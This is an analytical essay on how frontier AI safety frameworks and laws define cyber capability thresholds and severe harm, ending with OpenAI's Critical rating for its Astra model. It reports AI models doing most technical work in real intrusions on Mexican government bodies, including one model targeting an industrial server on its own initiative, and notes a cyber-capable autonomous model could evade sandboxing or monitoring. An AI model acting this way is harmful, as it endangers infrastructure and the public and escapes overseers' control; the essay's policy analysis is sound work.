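# Cyber thresholds in frontier safety frameworks and the scale of harm they assume

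## What a cyber threshold is and how cyberattacks unfold

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer states which abilities of its most advanced ("frontier") models would be dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do if it finds them. Most frameworks cover cyberattacks, usually alongside biological weapons and the automation of AI research. The cyber part sets one or more capability thresholds, each describing something a model might be able to do, such as breaking into a well-defended network or helping an unskilled person to do so. A model that reaches a threshold must have stronger safeguards.

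The earliest frontier AI safety policy dates from September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, the research organisation that first proposed such policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one. By December 2025, twelve companies had published theirs, nine of them with capability thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

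### The if-then form

A frontier safety framework is a conditional promise. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the basic form, in which if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further training until they are. The developer tests a model, compares the results with the threshold, and judges whether the model has reached it or come close. If it has, the developer restricts what users can get from the model, for instance by training it to refuse harmful requests and by monitoring for misuse. The developer also guards the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who steals them can undo the refusal training. Part of the appeal is political, because people who think dangerous capability is imminent and people who think it is decades off can agree to the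 same promise, which requires little until the condition is met.

Developers usually tie their cyber commitments to a model's capability, although the underlying concern is harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, compares this approach with two alternatives. A threshold based on the computing power used in training is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. A threshold based on risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm, uses the right quantity but is very hard to estimate. Capability falls between the two, but it is still a proxy. Each capability threshold rests on a judgement that a model with that ability could cause harm of a certain size, and developers differ on how much harm counts as severe and how they word the ability.

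### How an attack unfolds

Security specialists describe an attack as a "kill chain", a sequence of steps that each have to work before the next can begin. Analysts at Lockheed Martin adapted the term from military use in 2011. Published versions divide the chain differently. This section uses five steps and illustrates them with an invented example.

Suppose the billing clerks at a mid-sized town's water utility log in from home through a remote-access program. Attackers begin by finding a flaw in that program, a mistake in the code that lets an outsider do something the designers never intended. To use the flaw, they need an exploit, which is code or a procedure that turns the flaw into unauthorised access. They use the exploit to get into one clerk's computer. It holds little worth stealing, so they move through the office network, collecting passwords and looking for accounts with wider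 permissions, until they can open the server that holds the customer records. Then they copy the records, scramble the billing database and demand money.

Attackers skip steps when they can. Assante and Lee (2015), in *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain*, a guide for people who defend industrial plants, point out that someone who already has a working login needs no exploit. Skill at finding flaws is therefore one of several ways into a company's network, and a stolen password works just as well.

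A break-in of this kind is a single intrusion, meaning unauthorised access to one organisation's systems. It can be costly without interrupting the service the organisation provides. American Water, the largest regulated water company in the United States, discovered an intrusion in October 2024, shut down some of its systems and stopped billing customers. The company serves more than 14 million people, and ABC News' *American Water cyberattack renews focus on protecting critical infrastructure* reports that their water service was unaffected.

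The difficulty of the early steps depends on the kind of flaw the attackers have. If the flaw is known, the software's maker has usually issued a patch, and the attack works only where someone has not installed it. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists and even a diligent utility is exposed. Nearly every developer in the Frontier Model Forum treats the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major marker of danger. This ability matters most against hardened targets, which have up-to-date software, layered defences and active monitoring. If our utility last updated its remote-access program three years ago, attackers don't need a zero-day to break in.

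Several frameworks make success against well-protected, or "hardened", systems part of a threshold, but the Forum found little agreement on what good protection consists of. Meta's framework gives two examples, full patching and a second proof of identity at login, but a network could have both and still go unmonitored at night.

### Uplift and autonomous operation

A model can help human attackers carry out the billing-office attack, or it can carry out the attack itself. The Forum reports that the industry's cyber thresholds have largely converged on these two roles.

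Uplift is the extra success, speed or scale that human attackers gain from using the model, compared with what they could have managed using a search engine and existing hacking tools. The most direct way to measure it is a controlled trial in which one group works on security tasks with the model and another works without it. Frameworks describe the relevant uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", but there is no agreement on how much uplift each word means.

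The effect of a model's help also depends on who gets it. A novice who could never have got past the remote-access program might now manage it, while a competent gang that used to break into one utility a month might break into forty. Most thresholds concern the novice. The Forum concedes that frameworks generally leave out skilled and well-funded groups, such as those working for states, although these may be able to do the most harm. It also leaves open whether to count the combined effect of many slightly better novices or only what one attacker could achieve.

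In autonomous operation, a person gives the model a goal, and the model finds the flaw, breaks in, moves through the network and takes the records without human direction at each step. The Forum is mainly worried about the speed and number of such attacks. Copies of a model can work on many targets at once, around the clock, while a human crew has to sleep and can attend to only a limited number of networks.

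Real cases fall somewhere between uplift and autonomy. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several Mexican government bodies, including a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. The security company Dragos helped to investigate, and its *AI in the Breach* describes a human who set the tasks and a model that did most of the technical work. Claude wrote a 17,000-line attack program with 49 modules and kept revising it as parts failed, doing days or weeks of development in hours. The techniques were publicly documented. In threshold terms this was uplift, since a person gave instructions throughout, but one episode looks more like autonomy. While surveying the office network, Claude found a server linked to the utility's industrial equipment, identified it as a valuable target and looked for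 ways in. Dragos found no sign that the attacker had meant to target industrial equipment. Claude tried a long list of likely passwords, but none worked, and Dragos saw no evidence that the intrusion got any closer to the equipment.

### From one billing office to a region without water

Attackers who do the same thing to forty utilities are running a campaign, a coordinated set of intrusions against many organisations. If all forty use the same remote-access program, one exploit may get the attackers into every network, but they still have to explore each one, find its records and send a ransom note. A model that does this work cheaply would directly help them expand from one victim to forty. The damage grows roughly with the number of victims, but it is still damage to records, money and office work.

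The third event in the example, in which a region loses its water supply for two weeks, is infrastructure-scale harm. This term means the prolonged or widespread loss of a service on which a region or country depends. Attacks on forty billing offices would not reach this scale, because those offices do not operate the water supply.

The pumps are controlled by operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes how these systems differ from office ones. They often run unusual or proprietary software and use their own communication protocols. Control engineers usually maintain them, rather than office IT staff. The equipment commonly stays in service for ten to fifteen years, compared with three to five in an office. Operators have to plan outages days or weeks ahead, which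 delays patches, and some machines run operating systems that vendors no longer support.

Many control systems are easier to attack because they lack encryption or password protection, and a flaw that an office would have fixed long ago may still be open. Assante and Lee nevertheless think a well-designed industrial network is easier to defend than an office network, since an intruder has to cross several monitored layers to reach the controls. Utilities lose that advantage when they connect the controls directly to the internet.

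Assante and Lee divide an industrial attack into two stages, the first of which closely resembles the billing-office break-in. In the second, the attackers have to learn how the particular plant works, build something that will have the effect they want on it, and test it on similar equipment, which they may have to buy. Crude disruption is much easier, since merely scanning a control network can accidentally knock devices offline. But to do serious and predictable damage, attackers have to manipulate the physical process itself, perhaps while feeding operators false readings so that nothing looks wrong.

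Attacks on American water systems in the summer of 2026 showed how much harm disruption alone can do. In April the EPA (2026), the US environmental regulator, and three security agencies had warned that attackers linked to Iran were exploiting operational technology at American water systems. Then, over two days in late July, attackers hit the controls of more than thirty water systems in Minnesota, close to the forty in the example. According to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* (2026), they disabled the computerised controls in the city of Braham and shut down its well and treatment plant until operators restored them. Plymouth, South St. Paul and Maple Plain lost automation or communications and ran their systems by hand. Stengle and Tucker (2026), in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant*, reported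 that water already stored in Braham's tower kept the supply going. At least seven states reported interrupted water or wastewater operations that week, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Some utilities told customers to boil their water, according to Lyngaas (2026), in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*.

These attackers had got past the billing office to the controls at dozens of sites, and had stopped at least one plant. But they had not overcome the tower, the hand-operated valves and the staff who restored the controls. To keep a region without water for two weeks, the attackers in the example would have to damage equipment that takes weeks to replace, or keep breaking the controls faster than operators can restore them. They would also have to do this at most of the forty utilities at once, since otherwise the neighbours could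 presumably send water. Attacking many utilities together saves less work at this stage. The forty may share a remote-access program, but each plant has its own pumps, layout and settings, so much of the second-stage work has to be repeated at every site.

It is less certain how high that barrier is today. Assante and Lee were writing in 2015, when knowledge of an industrial process had to come from a person who had it or was willing to spend months acquiring it. In the Mexican case, the model supplied some of that knowledge to an attacker who had shown none. It identified the industrial server, but that requires far less knowledge than wrecking a pumping station, and the attack stopped at the login page.

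### What developers can test

Developers cannot let a model attack a real water system to find out whether it could cut off a region's supply, so they use substitute tests. Three kinds recur throughout the published evidence. A capture-the-flag task is a security puzzle that a model solves by retrieving a hidden string from a deliberately vulnerable system. An exploit benchmark is a standard set of software flaws, often real ones, and a model is scored on how many it can turn into working exploits. A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model can safely attempt a complete attack.

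Puzzles and benchmarks mostly test the first steps of the billing-office attack, finding the flaw and exploiting it. A range can test the whole attack, although the Forum notes that ranges may have no defenders. If a model repeatedly and cheaply broke into a realistic copy of the utility's office network, that would be good reason to expect single intrusions and some reason to expect a campaign.

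Developers did not originally need their tests to show more than that. The Carnegie Endowment primer explains that they have tended to choose tasks easier than the one they fear, because a model that fails the easy task can hardly manage the hard one. Failure is therefore reassuring, but success is much harder to interpret because the test leaves out the hard task's other obstacles, which in the example include the pumps, the water tower and the operators. It is unclear whether evidence that a model can break into one organisation, or forty, establishes that it could leave a region without water.

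## How much harm counts as severe

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic might not agree on whether a region that lost its water for two weeks had suffered severe harm. OpenAI defines the term with figures, and Google uses it without any. Anthropic instead uses "catastrophic risk", by which it means something larger. A California law and a European code have since added their own definitions.

### The definitions

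OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set the bar high on purpose so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with lesser harms. The definition may change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework after its Astra model came near the highest cyber threshold. In September, OpenAI still cited the existing framework when it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met that threshold.

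Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, is built around capability levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1, from April 2026, has a new glossary, but it doesn't include "severe", and the framework gives no figure for how much harm that means. This version also adds a lower grade of harm, "significant but not severe", again without a figure, so a reader can't tell where one grade ends and the other begins. The lower grade doesn't yet apply to cyberattacks, only to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and to models that might undermine human control.

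Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic intends the term's plain meaning and declines to adopt any statutory definition. The first version, from 2023, tied "catastrophe" to events of a stated magnitude, but the current one gives no general figure. It has one concrete yardstick for novel chemical and biological weapons, an event with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19, but no equivalent for cyberattacks.

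The statute that Anthropic mentions by name is California's Senate Bill 53. The text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's archive of AI laws, sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident to which the model materially contributes. Expert-level assistance from a model is enough for weapons of mass destruction, but a cyberattack counts only if the model itself carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The cyber clause therefore excludes uplift to a human attacker, however much damage the attacker does. The break-ins at Mexican government bodies, where a person set the tasks throughout, would probably not have qualified even if they had cost billions.

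The figures came out of a legislative negotiation. The California Assembly analysed an earlier draft that set the number of people at 100, and the number had fallen to 50 by the time of a later Assembly analysis. From 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but the act doesn't require it to revisit the harm figures.

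European law sets no figure for severe harm. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one with a significant impact on the Union market that can spread "at scale across the value chain", because of a model's reach or its effects on matters such as public health and safety. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies this definition to general-purpose AI, and the European Commission tells developers that they can rely on the Code to comply with the Act. Its cyber category covers risks from enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems", which a model can do by significantly lowering the barriers for attackers or significantly increasing the impact they can have. The Code describes the outside attackers against whom a developer must guard its models as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, but it gives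 no comparable figure for the damage they might do.

Developers have responded by writing separate documents for the law. Anthropic published one in December 2025, with its own tiers for cyber offence. In a policy proposal the following June, Anthropic (2026) recommended that governments define catastrophic risk in line with SB 53, a far lower bar than the one in its own policy. The two positions are compatible, since a government may reasonably want reports about risks that a company does not count among the worst. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, follows California's figures but counts only deaths, not injuries. It also calls these risks of "severe harm", a term that in OpenAI's other framework requires hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI (2026) says that other framework is still the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

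| Document | Term | Harm to people | Economic harm | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No period or number of events stated |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Systemic risk | More than 50 killed | $1 billion in property damage or loss | Single incident |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | Severe harm | No figure | No figure | None stated |
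| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Catastrophic risk | No figure; "existential threats" | No figure; destabilised global systems | None stated |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Single incident; a cyberattack must lack meaningful human oversight |
| EU Code of Practice | Cyber offence | No figure | No figure | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks |

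### Real attacks on this scale

NotPetya is usually named as the most expensive cyberattack on record. In June 2017 Russian military hackers hid a destructive program in updates to a Ukrainian accounting package. Within hours it spread to companies around the world and wiped their computers. In 2018 the journalist Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* that the White House had estimated the damage at more than $10 billion, which the former homeland security adviser Tom Bossert confirmed to him. The White House did not publish how it reached this figure. The losses Greenberg listed for six large companies, including Merck, FedEx and Maersk, add up to about $2.3 billion, so most of the estimated total comes from victims whose losses are harder to trace.

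NotPetya cost about $10 billion, ten times the $1 billion figure in California's SB 53. OpenAI's "hundreds of billions" must mean at least $200 billion, so NotPetya reached at most a twentieth of that threshold. The uncertainty in the official estimate hardly matters here, because NotPetya would still have cost five times California's figure if the true cost was half the estimate, and at most a tenth of OpenAI's if it was double.

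The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that grades cyber incidents for insurers, estimated the cost to the UK economy at £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion), with a modelled range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. The estimate covers more than 5,000 organisations, many of them suppliers that could not deliver to the closed factories. It was made in October 2025, when production was just restarting, and depended on how quickly the factories would recover. On the central figure, the attack cost about two and a half times California's $1 billion threshold and about an eightieth of $200 billion.

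The other two cases both involved energy supplies, and their costs are harder to estimate. In December 2015 attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers remotely. About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours, according to a 2016 analysis by Robert Lee, Michael Assante and Tim Conway. Staff restored the supply by driving to substations and closing the breakers by hand. There is no standard estimate of the economic cost, but a few hours without power for that many customers is unlikely to have cost anything near $1 billion.

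Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45 percent of the fuel used on the American East Coast, shut its pipeline for five days in May 2021 after criminals got into its office network. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, roughly half of which the Justice Department recovered. The ransom is the only firm number, but it's a poor measure of the harm. Drivers queued for petrol and stations ran dry across the Southeast, and there is no agreed total for the cost. It's also unclear how much of that cost to attribute to the attackers, because the company closed the pipeline itself as a precaution.

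None of these four attacks met OpenAI's definition of severe harm or destabilised global systems in Anthropic's sense, and no other recorded cyberattack is known to have done either. NotPetya and probably the Jaguar Land Rover attack were large enough for SB 53, but neither could count under the act because no frontier model carried them out. NotPetya fits the European wording best because it was sophisticated, reached critical systems and spread from company to company. The Ukrainian grid attack was sophisticated and hit a critical system, but people could reasonably disagree about whether a six-hour outage was large-scale. The Colonial attack meets the part about critical systems but not the part about sophistication, because the attackers needed only a stolen password. Nobody can check any of the four against Google's definition.

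Ranking these attacks by cost also almost reverses their order by harm to infrastructure. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover stopped car production, but the public lost no essential service. The Ukrainian attack cut power to hundreds of thousands of homes and businesses and probably cost much less. Financial cost is therefore a poor guide to whether a region can still get water or power. An attack could pass the $1 billion mark without affecting infrastructure, and a short, frightening loss of an essential service could fall well below it.

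### What the figures leave open

OpenAI's definition doesn't specify whether the damage must come from one event or can build up over a year. Twenty attacks the size of NotPetya would cause $200 billion in damage, as would eighty the size of the one on Jaguar Land Rover, so a model that helped many gangs at once might produce that total without any single disaster. OpenAI's text supports both readings. One of its tests for deciding which risks to track is that the harm must be felt immediately or be impossible to remedy, which suggests a single event. But the danger it associates with its lower cyber threshold is a greater volume of existing kinds of attack. No attack so far has come close to $200 billion, so this makes sense mainly if losses are added together.

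Adding up losses also requires deciding which ones to include. The FBI counted $16.6 billion in reported internet crime losses for 2024, but much of that came from investment fraud and similar deception, without the kind of break-in the thresholds describe. At that rate, losses would take twelve years to reach $200 billion. SB 53 requires the harm to come from a single incident, which rules out a yearly total, but the act doesn't define "incident". NotPetya was one release of one program and looks like a single incident with thousands of victims. Attacks on forty utilities over a month through the same remote-access program might count as one incident or forty, which could determine whether the damage passes $1 billion.

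Thresholds also differ in whether they count all the damage or only the part that AI added. Suppose a skilled group could do $9.5 billion of damage on its own and $10 billion with a model's help. The total is ten times the $1 billion figure in California's SB 53, but the model added only $500 million. Under SB 53, the full amount counts if the model materially contributed, though the act has no formula for what is material. Google counts only the additional harm, measured against a world without generative AI. Similarly, OpenAI tracks a risk only if the same attacker could not achieve the outcome at the same scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.

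An old baseline is useful because it stays fixed. If developers compared each new model with last year's, every release might appear to add little risk while the total grew. However, when Google decides whether a release's remaining risk is acceptable, it can also consider what other public models already offer. Google may therefore judge that a model adds little risk in practice even if it far exceeds Google's fixed baseline.

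The thresholds can also be met by either casualties or economic damage, but the dollar amount per casualty varies widely. On the lowest reading of OpenAI's definition, the thresholds are 2,000 casualties or $200 billion, which is $100 million per person. In SB 53 the ratio is $20 million. American transport regulators value a prevented death at about $13 million when they weigh the costs and benefits of safety rules. At that value, 2,000 deaths amount to $26 billion, so OpenAI's economic threshold is nearly eight times as high as its human one. Counting injuries, which regulators value at less than deaths, would widen the gap. This matters more for cyberattacks than for biological weapons because most of the damage from cyberattacks so far has been financial.

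Cyberattacks can kill, but usually indirectly. In 2024, criminals disabled Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. King's College Hospital's trust later confirmed that a long wait for a test result had contributed to one patient's death. Deaths from a long water or power failure would be scattered among dialysis patients, people in care homes and people who drank unsafe water. Investigators would have to estimate the toll from excess deaths, and might well argue for years about whether it had passed 50, let alone 2,000.

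Which losses count is also uncertain. OpenAI counts economic damage, while California's SB 53 counts "damage to, or loss of, property", which can be tangible or intangible. An earlier draft of the bill referred to "damage to rights in money or property". Wiped computers and destroyed data fit the final wording fairly easily, but lost sales and idle factories may not, and they make up a good deal of the Jaguar Land Rover estimate. A court that read the phrase narrowly could put the damage from that attack below $1 billion.

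### Whether the figures set the thresholds

A developer could object that this expects too much of the figures, which are there to explain what a framework is for. A building code might similarly exist to prevent mass casualties without requiring the inspector to predict how many people a faulty staircase would kill. OpenAI's footnote supports this reading, because it presents the figures as a way of directing attention to the worst risks. The thresholds describe what a model can do, and an evaluator can test whether a model finds flaws in well-protected software without estimating the harm that would follow.

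The strongest evidence for the objection is in OpenAI's two frameworks. The highest cyber tier in the document written for regulators describes a model's abilities in almost the same words as the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework. Yet the document for regulators covers harms from $1 billion upwards, while the Preparedness Framework covers harms of hundreds of billions. OpenAI acknowledges that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. If the dollar figure had determined the wording, a two-hundredfold difference in the figure should have changed it.

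The developers justify their thresholds by reference to severe harm. OpenAI writes that its threat model for each area identifies risks of severe harm, and that it sets the thresholds to show when models become capable enough to pose those risks. Google is more explicit. It traces the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm and defines each critical level as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need. This method depends on the size of the harm, because stopping one car factory takes different abilities from keeping a region without water. A developer that has not decided how much harm it means cannot say which abilities are the minimum.

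A model able to cause $200 billion of damage can presumably also cause $1 billion, but a threshold set for the larger harm would come late for the smaller one. A model might become able to carry out a billion-dollar attack long before it could find and use unknown flaws across many critical systems. The lower threshold, which also calls for safeguards, would have to cover that attack. That may be sensible, but OpenAI justifies the lower threshold in the Preparedness Framework by severe harm too, using the same figure of hundreds of billions of dollars.

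The same step is missing from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers who want to follow the European code. Its sample cyber tier is for a model that could carry out damaging attacks by itself for no more than human experts would cost. A model reaches the tier when it can solve, half the time, security challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR says it chose this level because such a model could enable significant damage to critical infrastructure, large-scale data theft or widespread disruption. METR offers the tier only as an illustration and warns that its safeguards may not be sufficient. The template has a measurable test and a serious harm, but it does not explain why eight hours is the right level of skill for damaging a power grid, when the right level could be two hours or more than two hundred.

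## OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical, whose wording dates from April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced that version, describes High capability as amplifying existing pathways to severe harm and Critical capability as introducing unprecedented ones. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it. A model at Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not intend to release it.

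A model can reach either level in two ways, because OpenAI joined two alternatives with "or" in each definition.

| Alternative | What the model must do | Target | Human help | Harm that OpenAI attaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High: operations | Automate cyber operations from start to finish | "Reasonably hardened" targets | Not specified beyond "automating" | A larger volume of existing kinds of attack, which may tip the balance towards attackers |
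| High: flaws | Automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws | "Operationally relevant" flaws, with no stated level of protection | Not specified beyond "automating" | The same |
| Critical: flaws | Find unknown flaws and develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" | "Many hardened real-world critical systems" | None, though the model may use tools | Catastrophe from a lone actor, or hacked military, industrial or OpenAI systems |
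| Critical: operations | Devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish | Hardened targets | A high-level goal only | New kinds of operation, which OpenAI considers the most serious threat because they are unpredictable and scarce |

### Finding flaws or carrying out a whole attack

Two models at High may have quite different abilities, because a model can reach the level in two ways. One is to routinely find flaws and write working exploits for software that attackers care about, such as the remote-access program that the forty water utilities share. A model could do this on laboratory copies of the software, without ever entering anyone's network. The other is to get into a reasonably well-protected target, such as a billing office, move through its network and take the records. With a stolen password, a model could do all of that without finding a single flaw.

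Critical is divided the same way as High, but its conditions are harder to meet. High doesn't mention zero-days, so an "operationally relevant" flaw could be an old one that many organisations have failed to patch. Critical requires exploits for zero-days, flaws that nobody has patched, in many hardened critical systems. The model still only has to develop these exploits, without using them in an attack or causing physical disruption such as stopping a pump.

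The threshold covers developing exploits for many systems, but the catastrophe OpenAI warns of would come from a greater ability, "finding and executing end-to-end exploits for all software". OpenAI may have wanted to set the threshold well below that point, which would be sensible, but it doesn't explain how much of a margin it intended.

The other route to Critical requires a complete attack that uses a new strategy. Taken literally, this excludes a model that uses well-known techniques to break into one hardened bank after another without human help. That model would be at High, although the banks might lose just as much money. The attacks on Mexican government bodies were neither autonomous enough nor novel enough to qualify as Critical by this route.

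It's less clear how much a person may help a model at High. "Automating" an operation could mean that the model does everything, or that it does the laborious parts while someone chooses the next target. The second reading fits the rest of the framework better. OpenAI lists "long-range autonomy" separately, as an area for further research, and defines it as carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. If High already required that, the separate category would add little. OpenAI also describes a danger that arises only when a model has both cyber capability and long-range autonomy. Such a model could get around OpenAI's sandboxing or monitoring, leaving the company unable to track the model's other risks.

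OpenAI doesn't define several of the terms that determine whether a model meets a threshold, including "hardened", "critical systems" and "many", so it relies on judgement. It first runs automated tests, and is supposed to choose in advance a score that indicates a model may have reached a threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, then reviews the results and can ask experts for deeper work. The group weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

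### The level that OpenAI dropped

The first version of the framework, from December 2023, also had "low" and "medium" levels. A model was rated medium in cybersecurity if it made human operators sufficiently more productive at important tasks, such as developing a known exploit into an attack. OpenAI could still release a model rated medium. It removed the two lower levels in 2025, writing that they had not been "operationally involved" in its work.

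The medium level measured how much faster a model lets human attackers work, which the remaining levels don't. If a gang needs a week to turn a newly published flaw into an attack, a model might cut this to a day. Many utilities take longer than a day to install a patch, so the gang could then reach victims who used to be safe. Yet the model may not have automated anything from start to finish or discovered any flaws. The High definition opens with the general phrase "removing bottlenecks", which might be broad enough to cover this case, but the two examples that follow are both about automation.

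Outsiders also lost the early warning they had under the 2023 version, when they could see a model's rating rise from low to medium and expect High to come next. Now a model that gives attackers no help and one that saves them days of work can both be "below High". OpenAI still commits to publishing what it tested for each major release, so a specialist can follow the scores, but that takes more effort than reading a rating.

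### The version written for regulators

OpenAI brought back something like the medium level in May 2026, in the Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law. The framework sorts cyber capabilities into three tiers. Tier 1, the lowest, covers models that offer no more than public resources do, and also models that give "material technical assistance" to active operations using known methods. It roughly combines the low and medium levels of the 2023 framework. Its examples include coordinated campaigns against several organisations, and advice that helps attackers keep a campaign going for longer. The help that Claude gave in Mexico might well fit in this tier.

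Tier 2 repeats both alternatives from High and adds that the model must give substantial uplift to "small organizations". Its examples are more demanding than the High definition and include technical novelty in finding flaws, long stealthy campaigns or short aggressive ones, and enough consistency to scale up damage or avoid discovery. OpenAI labels them examples, so they are probably illustrations rather than requirements. If they are requirements, a model that only finds and exploits flaws would reach High but not Tier 2.

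Tier 3 keeps the "or" of the Critical definition, so a model can qualify through exploits alone. But its examples again combine the two routes, listing the discovery of unknown flaws alongside campaigns that a model directs by itself. A regulator who read only the examples could easily conclude that a Tier 3 model must be able to sustain a whole attack. OpenAI calls the tiers "measurable thresholds", but none of them contains a number.

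### From High to "cannot rule out"

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first that it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model had reached the threshold, but applied the High safeguards as a precaution. The published evidence came from tests such as an internal set of capture-the-flag tasks and CVE-Bench, a benchmark of known software flaws. By September, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), newer models were doing so well on both tests that the company had stopped using them as benchmarks.

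OpenAI also placed GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, at High. It published Sol's results on harder benchmarks, including ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits. Sol was much weaker against unfamiliar software. When OpenAI later tested Sol and its successor on 22 targets, 21 of which involved zero-days, Sol broke into one and its successor broke into ten.

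On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the successor model, Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and the opinions of experts. It did not publish scores, name the tests, or say which of the two routes to Critical it had in mind.

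"Cannot rule out" means that Astra had done too well for OpenAI to be confident that the model was below the threshold. It does not mean that Astra had produced a set of zero-day exploits or carried out a new kind of attack, and it gives no probability that Astra could. A developer may be unable to rule out a threshold because the model is extremely capable, or because the tests are too easy to separate a very good model from a dangerous one. OpenAI had acknowledged the second possibility in May, when it wrote that some tests can help rule out a threshold but that passing them does not establish that a model has reached it.

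The statement still had practical consequences, because the framework requires extra safeguards even for models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Acting before the level is confirmed is reasonable, because a developer that waited for proof would be running the decisive tests on an unsecured model.

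On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that there was preliminary evidence that Astra "may" meet the Critical threshold. A day later, eWeek presented this as settled in its headline, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). It was not until 1 September that OpenAI announced it now believed Astra met the threshold. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, which *Safety overview* (2026) called the most capable model OpenAI had broadly deployed.

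In the final classification in its system card, OpenAI "determined" that GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical in cybersecurity. In biology and chemistry, it is "treating" the model as High as a precaution, which later laboratory studies might overturn.

The rating describes what the model can do without its safeguards, and ordinary users can access much less of that capability. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would have the most advanced cyber features at first.

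### Whether Astra fits the definition

OpenAI restated both routes to Critical in September and stressed that either is sufficient, but it did not specify which one Astra had taken. Its plain-language summary suggests the first, the route through flaws. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research, told reporters that Astra could discover unknown flaws and work out exploits for them "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step", according to Axios. This description loosens some of that route's conditions. It omits "critical" and "all severity levels", and it replaces "without human intervention" with the absence of step-by-step guidance.

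The most relevant evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI's experts set Astra to work on a browser and an operating system, both widely used and hardened. The experts could supervise the model but not give it ideas. OpenAI reports that Astra found several previously unknown flaws in each product. In the browser, it chained exploits to escape the sandbox, which is meant to contain malicious web pages. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

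These results fit "functional zero-day exploits" and "real-world" very well, and "without human intervention" fairly well. Astra's first browser exploit worked on a build that lacked some of the protections in the public release. The experts noticed this afterwards and asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official version, which it did. It would be harsh to count this as intervention, because the experts corrected the target but didn't help with the attack.

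The term "hardened" is more contentious. Irregular, a security company, tested the model for OpenAI. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, describes previously unknown flaws that Astra found and exploited in a database system, a mobile device and a browser's JavaScript engine. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and it ran its own browser test with the sandbox switched off. Its results and OpenAI's can both be right, since the targets and conditions differed. OpenAI gave Astra the target's source code and up to 64 subordinate agents, which may explain the difference. Still, in an outside company's tests the model fell just short of the condition on which the Critical rating depends, and the framework offers no definition of "hardened" that could settle whether the model meets it.

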